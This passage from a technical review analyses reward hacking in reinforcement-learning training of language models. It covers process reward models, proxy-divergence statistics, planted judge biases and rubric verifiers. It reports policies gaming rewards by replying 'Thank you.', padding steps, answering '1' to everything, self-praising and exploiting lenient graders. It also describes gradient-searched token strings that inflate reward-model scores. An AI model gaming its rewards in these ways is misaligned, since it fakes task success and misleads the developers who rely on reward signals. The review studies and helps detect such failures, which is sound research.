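If 30 per cent of rollouts pass and the passing rollouts have an average quality of 0.6, the logged process reward is 0.18. If 60 per cent later pass but their average quality falls to 0.5, the logged reward is 0.30. It has risen by two-thirds, although the reasoning it is supposed to measure has become worse.

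The log could instead leave out failed rollouts. The curve would then fall from 0.6 to 0.5 in this example, which is closer to what a designer wants to know. This average can still mislead because the set of passing rollouts changes during training, and perhaps only the most careful responses pass early on. The safest method is to score every rollout for the log and apply the gate only when calculating the reward.

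Liu and colleagues calculate the process reward only for texts that pass the gate, and they do not say whether their graph omits the others or counts them as zero. If it counts them as zero, part of the rise could come from more texts passing the gate. That cannot explain the whole rise, because scores on their separate test of reflection quality, which has no gate, also rose from 0.586 to 0.805. The process reward did improve what it measured, at least according to a language model applying the same three criteria.

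If wrong answers count as zero in Thyme's consistency curve, average consistency among correct answers rose from 0.15/0.5 = 0.30 to 0.35/0.7 = 0.50. Had it stayed at 0.30, the higher pass rate would have raised the curve only from 0.15 to 0.21, so most of the rise to 0.35 would reflect better consistency among correct answers.

Under this method of logging, the consistency curve can never go above the result curve, so part of the gap between them comes from the logging. But final consistency is low however the log treats wrong answers. Among the 70 per cent of rollouts that were correct, it averaged at most 0.50 if the 0.35 is an average over all rollouts, and 0.35 if it is an average over correct answers only. So the judge still often found that a correct answer did not follow from the reasoning before it, although the judge saw only the end of that reasoning.

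### Perfect correlation without any agreement

Process and answer rewards can follow exactly the same trend over training even when the process reward cannot be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. The following table shows five checkpoints from an invented training run, with ten rollouts for the same prompt at each.

| Checkpoint | Correct rollouts | Average answer reward | Process score of each right answer | Process score of each wrong answer |
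|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The average process reward is always 0.1 above the average answer reward, so the correlation between the two averages is exactly 1. But within each batch, every rollout has the same process score, so under GRPO the process reward has no effect on training at these checkpoints. Both curves must have risen for some other reason, such as clearer writing, which the judge scores higher and which also helps the model avoid errors.

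Combining the rollouts from different checkpoints would hide this. Across all 50 rollouts, the correlation between process score and correctness is 0.29, but only because both rise during training. The score is useless within every batch. The same thing happens when a batch contains different prompts, because easy prompts tend to produce both right answers and tidy reasoning. A useful comparison must use rollouts for the same prompt from the same version of the model.

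### Three statistics and a legal experiment

Researchers have proposed several statistics to detect when a proxy diverges from the true reward. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) proposed two of them in *Better Call Reward*, where they deliberately trained a model on a poor proxy. They gave Qwen3-8B yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded three surface features of its responses: the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length. The reward did not depend on whether the response gave the right answer, or any answer. They trained the model with GRPO for 476 steps, using eight rollouts per question.

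The first statistic, the rolling correlation, is the ordinary correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the most recent scored rollouts. Sahoo and Shenk used a window of 128 rollouts, or 16 groups of eight. They treated a value near 1 as healthy and a drift towards zero or below as a warning.

The second is the regret gap. Let P_t and T_t be the smoothed proxy and true rewards at time t. Then

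regret gap = (P_t − P₀) − α(T_t − T₀)

Here α converts gains in true reward into the proxy's units, unlike the α in the writing experiment, which is a weight. It equals the covariance of the two rewards divided by the variance of the true reward, both measured over the first tenth of training. If the proxy gained 0.2 for each gain of 0.1 in the true reward during that period, α is 2. If the proxy later gains 1.0 in total and the true reward gains 0.3, the regret gap is 1.0 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

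In the legal experiment, the smoothed proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. The rolling correlation ended at −0.020 and the regret gap at 1.097. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072.

Almost all of this fall came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a readable answer dropped from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent. The training log suggests that responses grew until the 256-token limit cut off the answer, which the model was instructed to put on the last line. Responses averaged 136 tokens at step 5 and about 250 in the second half of training. The proxy encouraged this growth because it rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits within the limit.

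The researchers can't rule out that the model also learned to avoid answering. They prove that a policy that never answers scores at least as well under this proxy as an answering policy with the same surface features. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help separate the two explanations.

The trained model was right on 65.7 per cent of the roughly 35 questions it answered, up from 55.6 per cent before training. The 95 per cent interval runs from 49 to 79 per cent, so this is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54.2 to 20.0 per cent, but the trained model answered only five.

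Neither statistic captures the collapse very well. The rolling correlation was near zero through most of the run, which showed that the proxy was unrelated to correctness but not when things got worse. It also doesn't distinguish harmless proxies from harmful ones, because a proxy can be unrelated to correctness within every batch and still do damage by using up something the answer needs, in this case space. The search agent that gave up its checks to run more searches had the same problem.

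The definition of true reward also hides most of the damage. Sahoo and Shenk score a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. Before training, 50.0 per cent of answers were right and 40.0 per cent wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2 per cent were right and 3.7 per cent wrong, averaging about 0.04. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the true reward barely moved because wrong answers fell nearly as much as right ones.

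The regret gap is also weak because it assumes that the proxy and the true reward move together early in training. In this run, accuracy on the smaller question set fell from 0.500 to 0.333 between steps 15 and 45, within the first tenth of training, while the proxy rose. If the two rewards move in opposite directions during this period, α is negative, and a later fall in the true reward makes the gap smaller. For example, a proxy gain of 1.0 and a true loss of 0.3 give a gap of 0.4 when α = −2, compared with 1.6 when α = 2.

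The third statistic is the Goodhart gap, from Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*. It divides each reward by the size of its starting value before comparing them:

Goodhart gap = P_t / (|P₀| + ε) − T_t / (|T₀| + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If the proxy doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the gap is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The researchers add up the positive gaps over a run to measure the total damage from reward hacking.

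This statistic depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 to every proxy score doesn't affect GRPO training, but in the example the proxy would go from 10.2 to 10.4, and the gap would be 1.02 − 1.2 = −0.18. Many reward models have no natural zero, so the sign of the gap may mean very little.

It is also unstable when a reward starts near zero. In one run, Sahoo and colleagues recorded a gap of about −3 million. A first batch with no correct answers would be enough to cause this, because they set ε to roughly 0.00000012, and dividing a later accuracy of 0.36 by that gives 3 million. They interpret the mostly negative gaps as a sign that the proxy overstated performance, but in their formula a negative gap means that the true reward is higher relative to its starting value than the proxy is relative to its own.

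Plotting accuracy and the proxy separately avoids these problems of scale. In the legal experiment, a graph of accuracy would have been the clearest warning. The experiment's evidence applies most directly to training on a proxy alone. Adding a reward for correct answers would have given the model a reason to leave room for an answer, although Sahoo and Shenk estimate that this reward would need a weight of about 2 before a bare correct answer could compete with a long response that gave no answer.

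### Checks that make a joint rise informative

When both reward curves rise, the most direct additional check is whether the two rewards agree within a batch. At several saved checkpoints, a designer can sample a group of rollouts for each prompt, give every rollout a process score without the gate, and subtract the average score of rollouts with wrong answers from the average score of those with right answers. If three right answers average 0.7 and five wrong ones average 0.5, the difference is 0.2. Averaged over many prompts, the difference should stay positive throughout training. When answers are graded rather than marked right or wrong, the pairwise agreement in CONCUR serves the same purpose.

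Removing the gate matters here because a gate produces agreement by itself, as in CONCUR's mathematics tasks. The designer should also report how many prompts had both right and wrong answers, since only those can contribute. PPO does not need groups of rollouts, so an experiment like the writing one would have to generate them just for this comparison. It would also have to score the reflections that the training reward ignores, which are those in texts that lost to the reference.

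Agreement within batches still proves little if both scores come from the same judge. A second judge, preferably with a different rubric as well as a different model, can rescore the saved rollouts. If the first judge's process scores keep rising while the second's level off, the policy has probably learned something specific to the first judge's scoring. But two language models may both favor long or confident text, so some checks should not rely on a model's judgment at all. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to write and answer peer reviews, compares each citation with the log of what the agent retrieved, so an agent can't pass the check by inventing a plausible paper.

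A check that looks independent may still be too weak. Sahoo and Shenk tested whether the citations in their model's responses had a plausible form. On the smaller question set, all 12 case names they extracted after training passed, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times, but only a search of a legal database could show which cases exist. They also designed a separate score for how much a response merely looked like legal writing, but it depended almost entirely on length. The proxy rewarded length too, so the score rose close to its maximum and could no longer distinguish between responses.

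The last check is to measure the final result with a test that plays no part in training or in choosing when to stop, since a checkpoint chosen by its score on a test will tend to be one that did well on it by luck. Suitable tests are LoCoMo answers for the memory agent, whose reward did not depend on them, and WritingBench with its separate grader for the writing model. Wang and colleagues also tested the memory agent on nine tasks from a different benchmark, where it averaged 74.7 and the best competing system 66.4. Other tests can reveal declines that neither reward would show. The writing model's AIME score fell from 67.8 to 64.8 per cent during reinforcement learning, though this is about one problem in 30, and a comparison model trained without the process reward also lost 1.3 points.

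The held-out measure has to include every attempt, even those that produce no answer. In the legal experiment, accuracy on all 320 questions fell by 43 percentage points, but accuracy on the questions the model answered rose by 10.

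## Training runs in which process reward rises and results get worse

Sahoo and Shenk deliberately chose a poor proxy for their legal experiment, but results can also get worse with rewards that researchers expected to help, sometimes while the process score is still rising.

### A household agent with a learned process reward

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) trained an agent on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. A task might be to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The agent typed commands such as "go to shelf 1" and could take at most 30 actions per task. The policy and the process reward model were both language models with 3 billion parameters.

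The process reward model predicts how likely each action is to lead to success. Choudhury created its training labels by running the current policy on many tasks and averaging the outcomes of all rollouts that took the same action in the same situation. If three of four rollouts succeeded, the label would be 0.75, ignoring discounting. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to prefer actions with higher predicted success, with a penalty for large departures from the previous policy. The policy received no separate answer reward at this stage.

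With a process reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts, the success rate peaked at 82 per cent. It began to fall after 400 steps and reached 70 per cent, while the process reward on validation data kept rising.

Choudhury names two possible causes. The policy may drift into situations unlike those in the reward model's training data, or the reward model may have had too little data to generalise. To test the second, Choudhury also trained a process reward model on 70,000 rollouts. The published curves for this larger dataset plot the success rate but not the process reward, so readers can't tell whether reward hacking stopped. The paper is also inconsistent about how many rollouts produced its main results, success rates of 73.9 and 85.8 per cent after the first two rounds of training. Choudhury writes in one passage that each round used 10,000 rollouts, but in another attributes the same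 results to 70,000.

A separate experiment gives some support to the idea that small datasets contribute to the problem. In another run with 10,000 rollouts, success fell from 64 to 32 per cent before it recovered. Choudhury then based half the weight of each label on an estimate of how much the action would help a reference policy, which succeeded on 65 per cent of tasks. That estimate drew on 70,000 rollouts, and success rose much more steadily, to 82 per cent. The extra data may have helped, but the new labels also measured something different.

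Measuring success during training takes a lot of resources, so Choudhury looked for a warning of worsening results that would take fewer. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would not all make the same mistake, but all their scores rose. Choudhury gives no reason, but the data's shared origin may explain it. If the policy that generated the rollouts never tried the behaviour that later fooled the reward models, no part of the data contained an example of that behaviour failing. Averaging several models reduces only the errors that differ between them. The spread between their scores might still have widened, but Choudhury reports only that the scores rose.

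### Adding up step scores

Other process reward models judge whether each step is correct, and standard reinforcement learning values a step by adding its score to those of all later steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this addition is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. When scores are added, a wrong solution with many good steps can outscore a correct one, as Forbes and colleagues found. Cheng and colleagues propose PURE, a method that uses the lowest step score instead. Researchers often rank finished solutions this way already, because one wrong step can ruin an otherwise good solution.

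The scores in this example are invented. The padding steps restate the question.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong solution | 0.6, −0.4, 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Wrong solution with padding | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, −0.4, 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

Under summation, two padding steps are enough to lift the wrong solution above the correct one. Under the minimum rule they gain nothing.

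The two rules also differ in which steps they encourage. With no discounting and before a baseline is subtracted, summation gives the two padding steps values of 1.4 and 0.9 and the wrong step −0.2, so the update discourages the wrong step but encourages the padding most. PURE gives −0.4 to every step up to and including the worst one, and 0 to any step after it.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by reweighting the step scores and then adding them as usual:

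rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

A small T puts almost all the weight on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the wrong step in the padded solution gets 99.7 per cent of the weight.

The paper's example is a response with three planning steps followed by six steps of a solution that goes wrong. Summation gives the planning steps values of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gives every solution step a negative value, including the first, which the reward model had scored 0.90. Models trained with summation learned to plan without solving the problem.

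Cheng and colleagues compared the summation and minimum rules on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics. Both summation runs collapsed at step 25, although one also had an answer reward for a tenth of the problems. By step 80, their average score on five benchmarks was about 30 per cent, down from 39.5 before training. The matching runs with the minimum rule remained stable for more than 200 steps. This is good evidence that summation caused the early collapse, at least with this reward model.

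The minimum rule's advantage over ordinary answer rewards is less clear. The best checkpoint trained on process rewards alone has a published average of 49.3 per cent, but its five listed scores average 48.3, the same as for training on answer rewards alone. Adding answer rewards for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5.

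An agent can also pad its work with tool calls. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes an agent for chemistry tasks whose reward was recall, the share of the required tool calls that it made. The reward did not penalize extra calls, so the agent made about 18 calls per task, half of them duplicates. It used 98 per cent of the required tools, but its precision was 20 per cent. When the reward also counted precision, the agent made about three calls per task, close to the number required, and rarely repeated one.

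### Replies with no wrong steps

The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In a run with only process rewards, answer accuracy dropped sharply at step 270 while the process reward rose. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every experiment that used process rewards alone. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all.

They attribute the failure to the design of the reward model, which scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score cannot reflect that no solution follows. The minimum rule probably also contributes, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. This gives a short, harmless reply an advantage over a long solution. If the reward model scored "Thank you." at 0.5, that reply would beat the correct solution in the table, whose weakest step scored 0.2.

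A poorly chosen baseline also favoured solutions with fewer steps. The researchers subtracted the group's average step score once for every step, so if two solutions had the same total score, the one with more steps lost more. The model learned to put its whole response into a single, extremely long step.

Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems kept the mathematics run stable, because "Thank you." fails an answer check. The balance between process and answer rewards still mattered. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards for a different Qwen model, training collapsed at step 365. The answer checker had begun marking long, highly repetitive responses as correct four steps earlier.

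They conclude that these responses caused the collapse, and the timing fits. But giving such responses a reward of 0 did not reduce the collapse much. They say the model found forms of repetition that their detector missed. The repetition could also have been an early symptom of some other problem.

### Training without reference answers

Some researchers want to train models on problems without supplied answers, so they need a reward that doesn't depend on them. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried using process reward models alone. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics three times, each time with a different process reward model, including one built by Cheng and colleagues.

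Accuracy started at about 53 per cent in all three runs. Within 30 to 40 steps, it fell to 2.2 per cent in one run and to zero in the other two. With Cheng and colleagues' reward model, accuracy first rose to 55.2 per cent at step 20, so anyone who stopped checking then would have seen only an improvement.

Ye and colleagues report accuracy for these runs but not process scores, so the runs show that the rewards failed but not that the scores rose. The collapse was much faster than in Cheng and colleagues' own work, where training with the same reward model and the minimum rule lasted 270 steps. Ye and colleagues trained a smaller policy and may have combined the step scores differently.

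They did report both reward and accuracy for another method, which rewards each rollout for agreeing with the group's most common answer. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent. By the end, the model was answering "1" to almost every problem. That answer is correct for about 2.4 per cent of the problems, which accounts for the remaining accuracy.

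They explain this as a feedback loop. If an answer is slightly more common than the others, the reward makes it even more common, whether or not it is right. The model can increase agreement most easily by changing only the few tokens of the final answer, not the reasoning.

To test this, the researchers kept a reward for agreement but stopped it from acting directly on the answer tokens. Accuracy in the full version of their method rose from 53.0 to 63.7 per cent. Training also remained stable when they applied a quarter of the normal agreement signal to the answer tokens, but half led to a gradual decline and three-quarters to a rapid collapse. This is much stronger evidence for a cause than the timing of two curves, because the damage increased as the researchers increased the suspected cause.

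### Answer rewards that accept too much

Comparing answers with a reference prevents the emptiest forms of reward hacking, but the comparison can be too loose. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that in early experiments with an exact-match reward, search agents wrote very long answers to raise their chances of including the right one. A strict exact match would give such answers 0, so the check presumably accepted any answer that contained the reference. The researchers switched to F1, which penalises extra words. With a two-word reference, an answer of just those two words scores 1, while a 20-word answer that includes them scores 2 × 2/(20 + 2), or about 0.18.

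*Pangu DeepDiver* (Shi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares a loose and a strict grader for a search agent. The loose grader is a language model that scores answers from 1 to 10, and any score of 6 or more earns a reward of 1. The strict grader judges each answer three times and accepts it if at least two judgements are positive.

Under the loose grader, reward levelled off after about 80 steps. The researchers found no obvious problem with the learning rate, exploration, the search environment or the gradients. They then continued training from step 80 to step 120 with each grader. Accuracy on WebPuzzle, a test of 275 questions that need web searches, rose from 29.1 to 37.6 per cent with the strict grader and hardly changed with the loose one. On another set of 230 questions, continued loose grading lowered accuracy by 7 points, while strict grading raised it.

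The loose grader's rewards may have stopped separating better answers from worse ones. Answers that it scores 6, 7, 8 or 9 all earn a reward of 1, so a group made up only of such answers gives GRPO no training signal. This could explain the plateau but not the fall on the second test. To cause the fall, training must have reinforced something harmful, perhaps answers that deserved a 6 but that the strict grader would have rejected.

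The comparison somewhat favours the strict grader, because Shi and colleagues also used it to measure accuracy. Results got worse after the loose reward had levelled off, not while it was rising.

They also found that training reward rose along with the number of searches, and they present this as evidence that searching more improves performance. But when every successful rollout for a question had used search, each of those rollouts earned an auxiliary reward of 1.0, so part of the rise could have come from this bonus.

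An answer check can also be too strict. In *One Policy Is Enough*, a reward for reproducing the tools' results word for word made training less stable. Only 57 per cent of the numerical results matched exactly, although 92 per cent were within 1 per cent of the correct value.

### A search agent with five rewards

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent whose training score stayed near 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The score combined F1 with a grounding bonus, based on how much of the answer's wording appeared in the retrieved passages, and penalties for tool calls, repeated queries and malformed actions. The agent received the grounding bonus even when its answer was wrong.

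| Step | Training score | Exact match | What else the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one query per question |
| 1,302 | Collapse | "Bad" | Responses too long and cut off |
| 1,416 | Collapse again | "Bad" | Length limit had been doubled |

Verma argues that the agent collected the easier rewards and neglected accuracy, partly by searching a lot. The log does not support the claim about searching. At step 1,000 the agent was making about one query per question, and the reward penalised extra tool calls. A simpler explanation that fits the log better is that the agent searched once and took its answer from whatever came back. This would earn the grounding bonus and avoid the penalties, but it would fail on questions that need a second search.

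Verma also concludes that the reward's structure caused the later collapse, because doubling the length limit did not prevent it. That result rules out the length limit as the whole cause. But a later run that also summed the rewards without a gate got worse without collapsing, so something else in the training setup probably contributed.

Removing the auxiliary rewards did not solve the problem. Verma trained the agent on F1 alone and stopped the run at around step 600, after it had collapsed. That agent made many redundant searches, which the cost and repetition penalties had discouraged.

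### What developers have reported

Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek argued that general reasoning is hard to divide into steps, that judging a step is difficult, and that a learned process reward leads to reward hacking. Preventing the hacking would require retraining the reward model, which takes more computation and complicates training. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek relied on rules that check the answer and the format.

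R1's reasoning tended to mix languages, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read. Since readability was one of the developers' goals, this was a tradeoff between goals rather than reward hacking.

A format reward can also hold back learning without causing a visible fall in accuracy. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent that received a small format reward whether or not its answer was correct. The format score rose steadily while the correctness score fluctuated without clear improvement. When the developers gave the format reward only for correct answers, both scores rose.

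The developers call the first run reward hacking and say that training favoured the easier reward. Results changed after they altered how the reward was given, which suggests that the format reward was holding them back. This may have happened because weights cancel in GRPO when every answer in a group is wrong, giving even a small format reward full influence. The developers also conclude that training will always exploit the weakest part of a reward, but that claim goes well beyond what a comparison of two curves can support.

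### Single runs and missing measurements

Most of these results come from one run per setting, and runs with identical settings can end with different scores. Verma estimates that this variation has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two methods would take about 16 runs of each. The collapses to near zero are clear by that standard, but the 7-point falls in the two search agents need to be confirmed with more runs.

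Small tests add further uncertainty. Many of Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions from each of several datasets. If the fall from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent was measured on six such datasets, it was about 1.7 standard errors, treating the two scores as independent. Even with 500 questions per dataset, Verma's best agent averaged 30.8 per cent in one evaluation and 23.1 per cent in another, and Verma has not established why.

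The choice of checkpoint can also hide a failure. In the main results table of Ye and colleagues, rewarding the most common answer appears to raise the small Qwen model's average score from 24.0 to 32.6 per cent. For methods that later collapsed, they reported the checkpoint with the best validation score. This is a fair way to compare what each method can achieve, but the table does not show that the run ended with the model answering "1" to everything.

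It is hard to say how common such failures are. Several of the examples here are baselines in papers that propose a remedy, so the researchers had a reason to look for the failure and publish it, while failures that nobody notices go unreported. Cheng and colleagues caught the failure at step 270, while the process reward was still rising, only because they logged answer accuracy in a run that did not use it for training.

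## Attacks and planted flaws that test auxiliary rewards

Verma's search agent lost accuracy, and the log was not enough to identify which of several possible faults was responsible. Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting a known flaw in a reward, or by searching for text that the reward scores wrongly. They then know which behaviour to count, and they can compare the result with a run without the flaw. These experiments give little evidence about how often gaming happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose conditions in which they expected to see it.

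### Three levels of pressure on process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three open process reward models for mathematics. Two are Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that estimate the chance that a solution will succeed. Their score for the last step is used as the score for the whole solution. The third, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, checks steps for errors, and its lowest step score is used as the solution's score.

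The mildest test was to edit existing solutions or their questions and score the solutions again. A good reward model's score should stay the same when only the wording changes and fall when an edit makes the reasoning wrong. The average changes in score for the two larger models were as follows.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier solution | −0.01 | −0.03 |
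| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers changed in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Different question substituted | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording did not affect either model's scores, but a false assumption hardly changed Skywork's. According to the paper's text, Skywork reliably penalised substituted questions and Qwen mostly missed them, but the paper's averages slightly favour the opposite conclusion.

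The next, stronger attack used the reward model's gradients to search automatically for short strings of tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. Against the small Skywork model, a string of 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. It also raised the scores of eight solutions to unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's scores on unseen problems rose by at most 0.07, and the search found no string that worked well against Qwen.

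For the last test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on 2024 AIME problems, with the process reward as its only reward. With the small Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4 per cent. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop.

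The reward model that best resisted the token search failed fastest in training. The search could only add text to a flawed solution, but the policy could omit the solution. Cheng and colleagues' policy exploited the same weakness when it learned to reply "Thank you" instead of giving a solution.

The flat accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks because the starting model could solve almost none of these problems, and a year's AIME has only 30, so 4 per cent is about one problem. The paper has no run with an answer reward, which might not have raised accuracy either. The experiment does show that the process score can approach its maximum with no matching improvement in the answers.

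To test what the policy had learned from the small Skywork model, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions to unseen problems without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. They attribute the lost 0.169, which is 43 per cent of the gain, to style. The remaining 57 per cent is not necessarily better reasoning, because rewording preserves other features that could also have raised the score, such as the number and order of the steps. The researchers also did not reword the starting model's solutions, which would have shown how much rewording by itself lowers the score.

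In the editing test, rewording ordinary solutions had done almost no harm. That test used the larger Skywork reward model, which may explain part of the contrast. But training had also steered the policy towards wording that the reward model happened to score highly, and ordinary solutions may contain little of it. A reward model can therefore pass a test on existing text and still have a weakness that training exposes.

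### Planting a bias in a judge

Tiwari and colleagues had to infer what the policy was exploiting, but Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) chose the weakness themselves in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their training environment, CHERRL, a language model scores each response against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second copy of the model checks each response for one habit, such as praising its own quality, and adds 0.5 if the habit is present. The rubric score, which they call the clean reward, corresponds to the answer reward, and the bonus is an auxiliary reward without a gate.

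They planted four habits, one at a time, in two kinds of task: following detailed instructions (VerInstruct) and answering medical questions (HealthBench). The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They counted hacking as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly widened the gap between total and clean reward and the habit had become common among top-scoring responses.

| Task | Habit that earns the bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
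|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Friendly closing remarks | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Set words or phrases | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Set words or phrases | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Friendly closing remarks | None | – |
| Medical | Three-part format | None | – |

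The odds ratio compares how common the habit was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means good responses showed the habit less often than bad ones. Within each task, policies found a habit sooner when its odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the clean reward makes habits that already accompany good responses more common, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus.

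Six runs is a small sample, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how often a habit occurs. A habit that appears in 0.1 per cent of rollouts turns up in fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight, so GRPO can rarely reinforce it. The researchers think this rarity is probably why two runs showed no hacking, and they expect that longer training would have produced it.

Once hacking began, the habit usually spread by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The three-part format spread much more slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. When the researchers asked the policy model to produce each habit, it succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts for the format and at least 95 per cent for the others. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made the medical phrase habit start at step 70 instead of step 133, but did not change how fast the format spread.

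Flaws discovered late could still do a lot of damage. Training on the clean reward alone raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy finished at 44.4 with a bonus for phrases and 43.2 with a bonus for friendly closings, both below clean training but above the starting score. With a bonus for self-praise, it finished at 36.1. Only the self-praise run would clearly count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires a result below the starting policy's.

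### Finding the onset from a training log

Wang and colleagues knew when hacking began, so they could also test ways of detecting it. They built an agent that reads saved prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores. It compares early and late responses, guesses which habit might be earning reward, measures how common that habit is at different steps, and narrows down when it became common. Unlike the correlation statistics described earlier, this method doesn't require measuring the true reward.

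The agent detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the onset were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301. Hacking grew gradually in that run, so the onset ranged from step 301 to 443 depending on which of the researchers' thresholds was used. General coding agents also detected hacking in all six runs, but their onset estimates were off by an average of 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged samples from each step separately failed to detect hacking in three runs.

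This comparison does not measure false alarms, because hacking occurred in all six runs compared. The two other runs, which had no hacking, could have supplied a first estimate of how often the agent reports hacking in a healthy run. The agent also worked on finished logs, where hacking is most obvious in the late responses. During training, it would have to recognise hacking while it was still rare.

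### Wrong credit and missing criteria

A real judge has flaws that nobody planted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a rubric reward can fail. The verifier, the language model that applies the rubric, may give credit for a criterion that the response does not meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important.

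They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models served as a reference panel. At checkpoints 25 steps apart, the researchers took the criteria the verifier had newly begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected. If a response gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and all three models reject six of them, the share is 60 per cent.

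| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score held up until the end of training. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak verifier at a similar rate, which also grew during training.

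Both verifiers wrongly gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Shared weaknesses like these could also explain why Choudhury's ensemble of reward models gave no warning. A capable judge doesn't guarantee safety either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes a case where a policy trained against reasoning judges produced outputs that fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

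Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and compare the probabilities it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the policy has learned to satisfy the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak verifier, the training reward was still at or near its highest value when training ended.

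An incomplete rubric is harder to repair. Suppose a medical rubric lists ten facts that an answer should mention. One response mentions all ten and adds three false claims, while another mentions seven and contains no errors. Even a perfect verifier would score the first response 10 and the second 7, because the rubric has no criterion for false claims.

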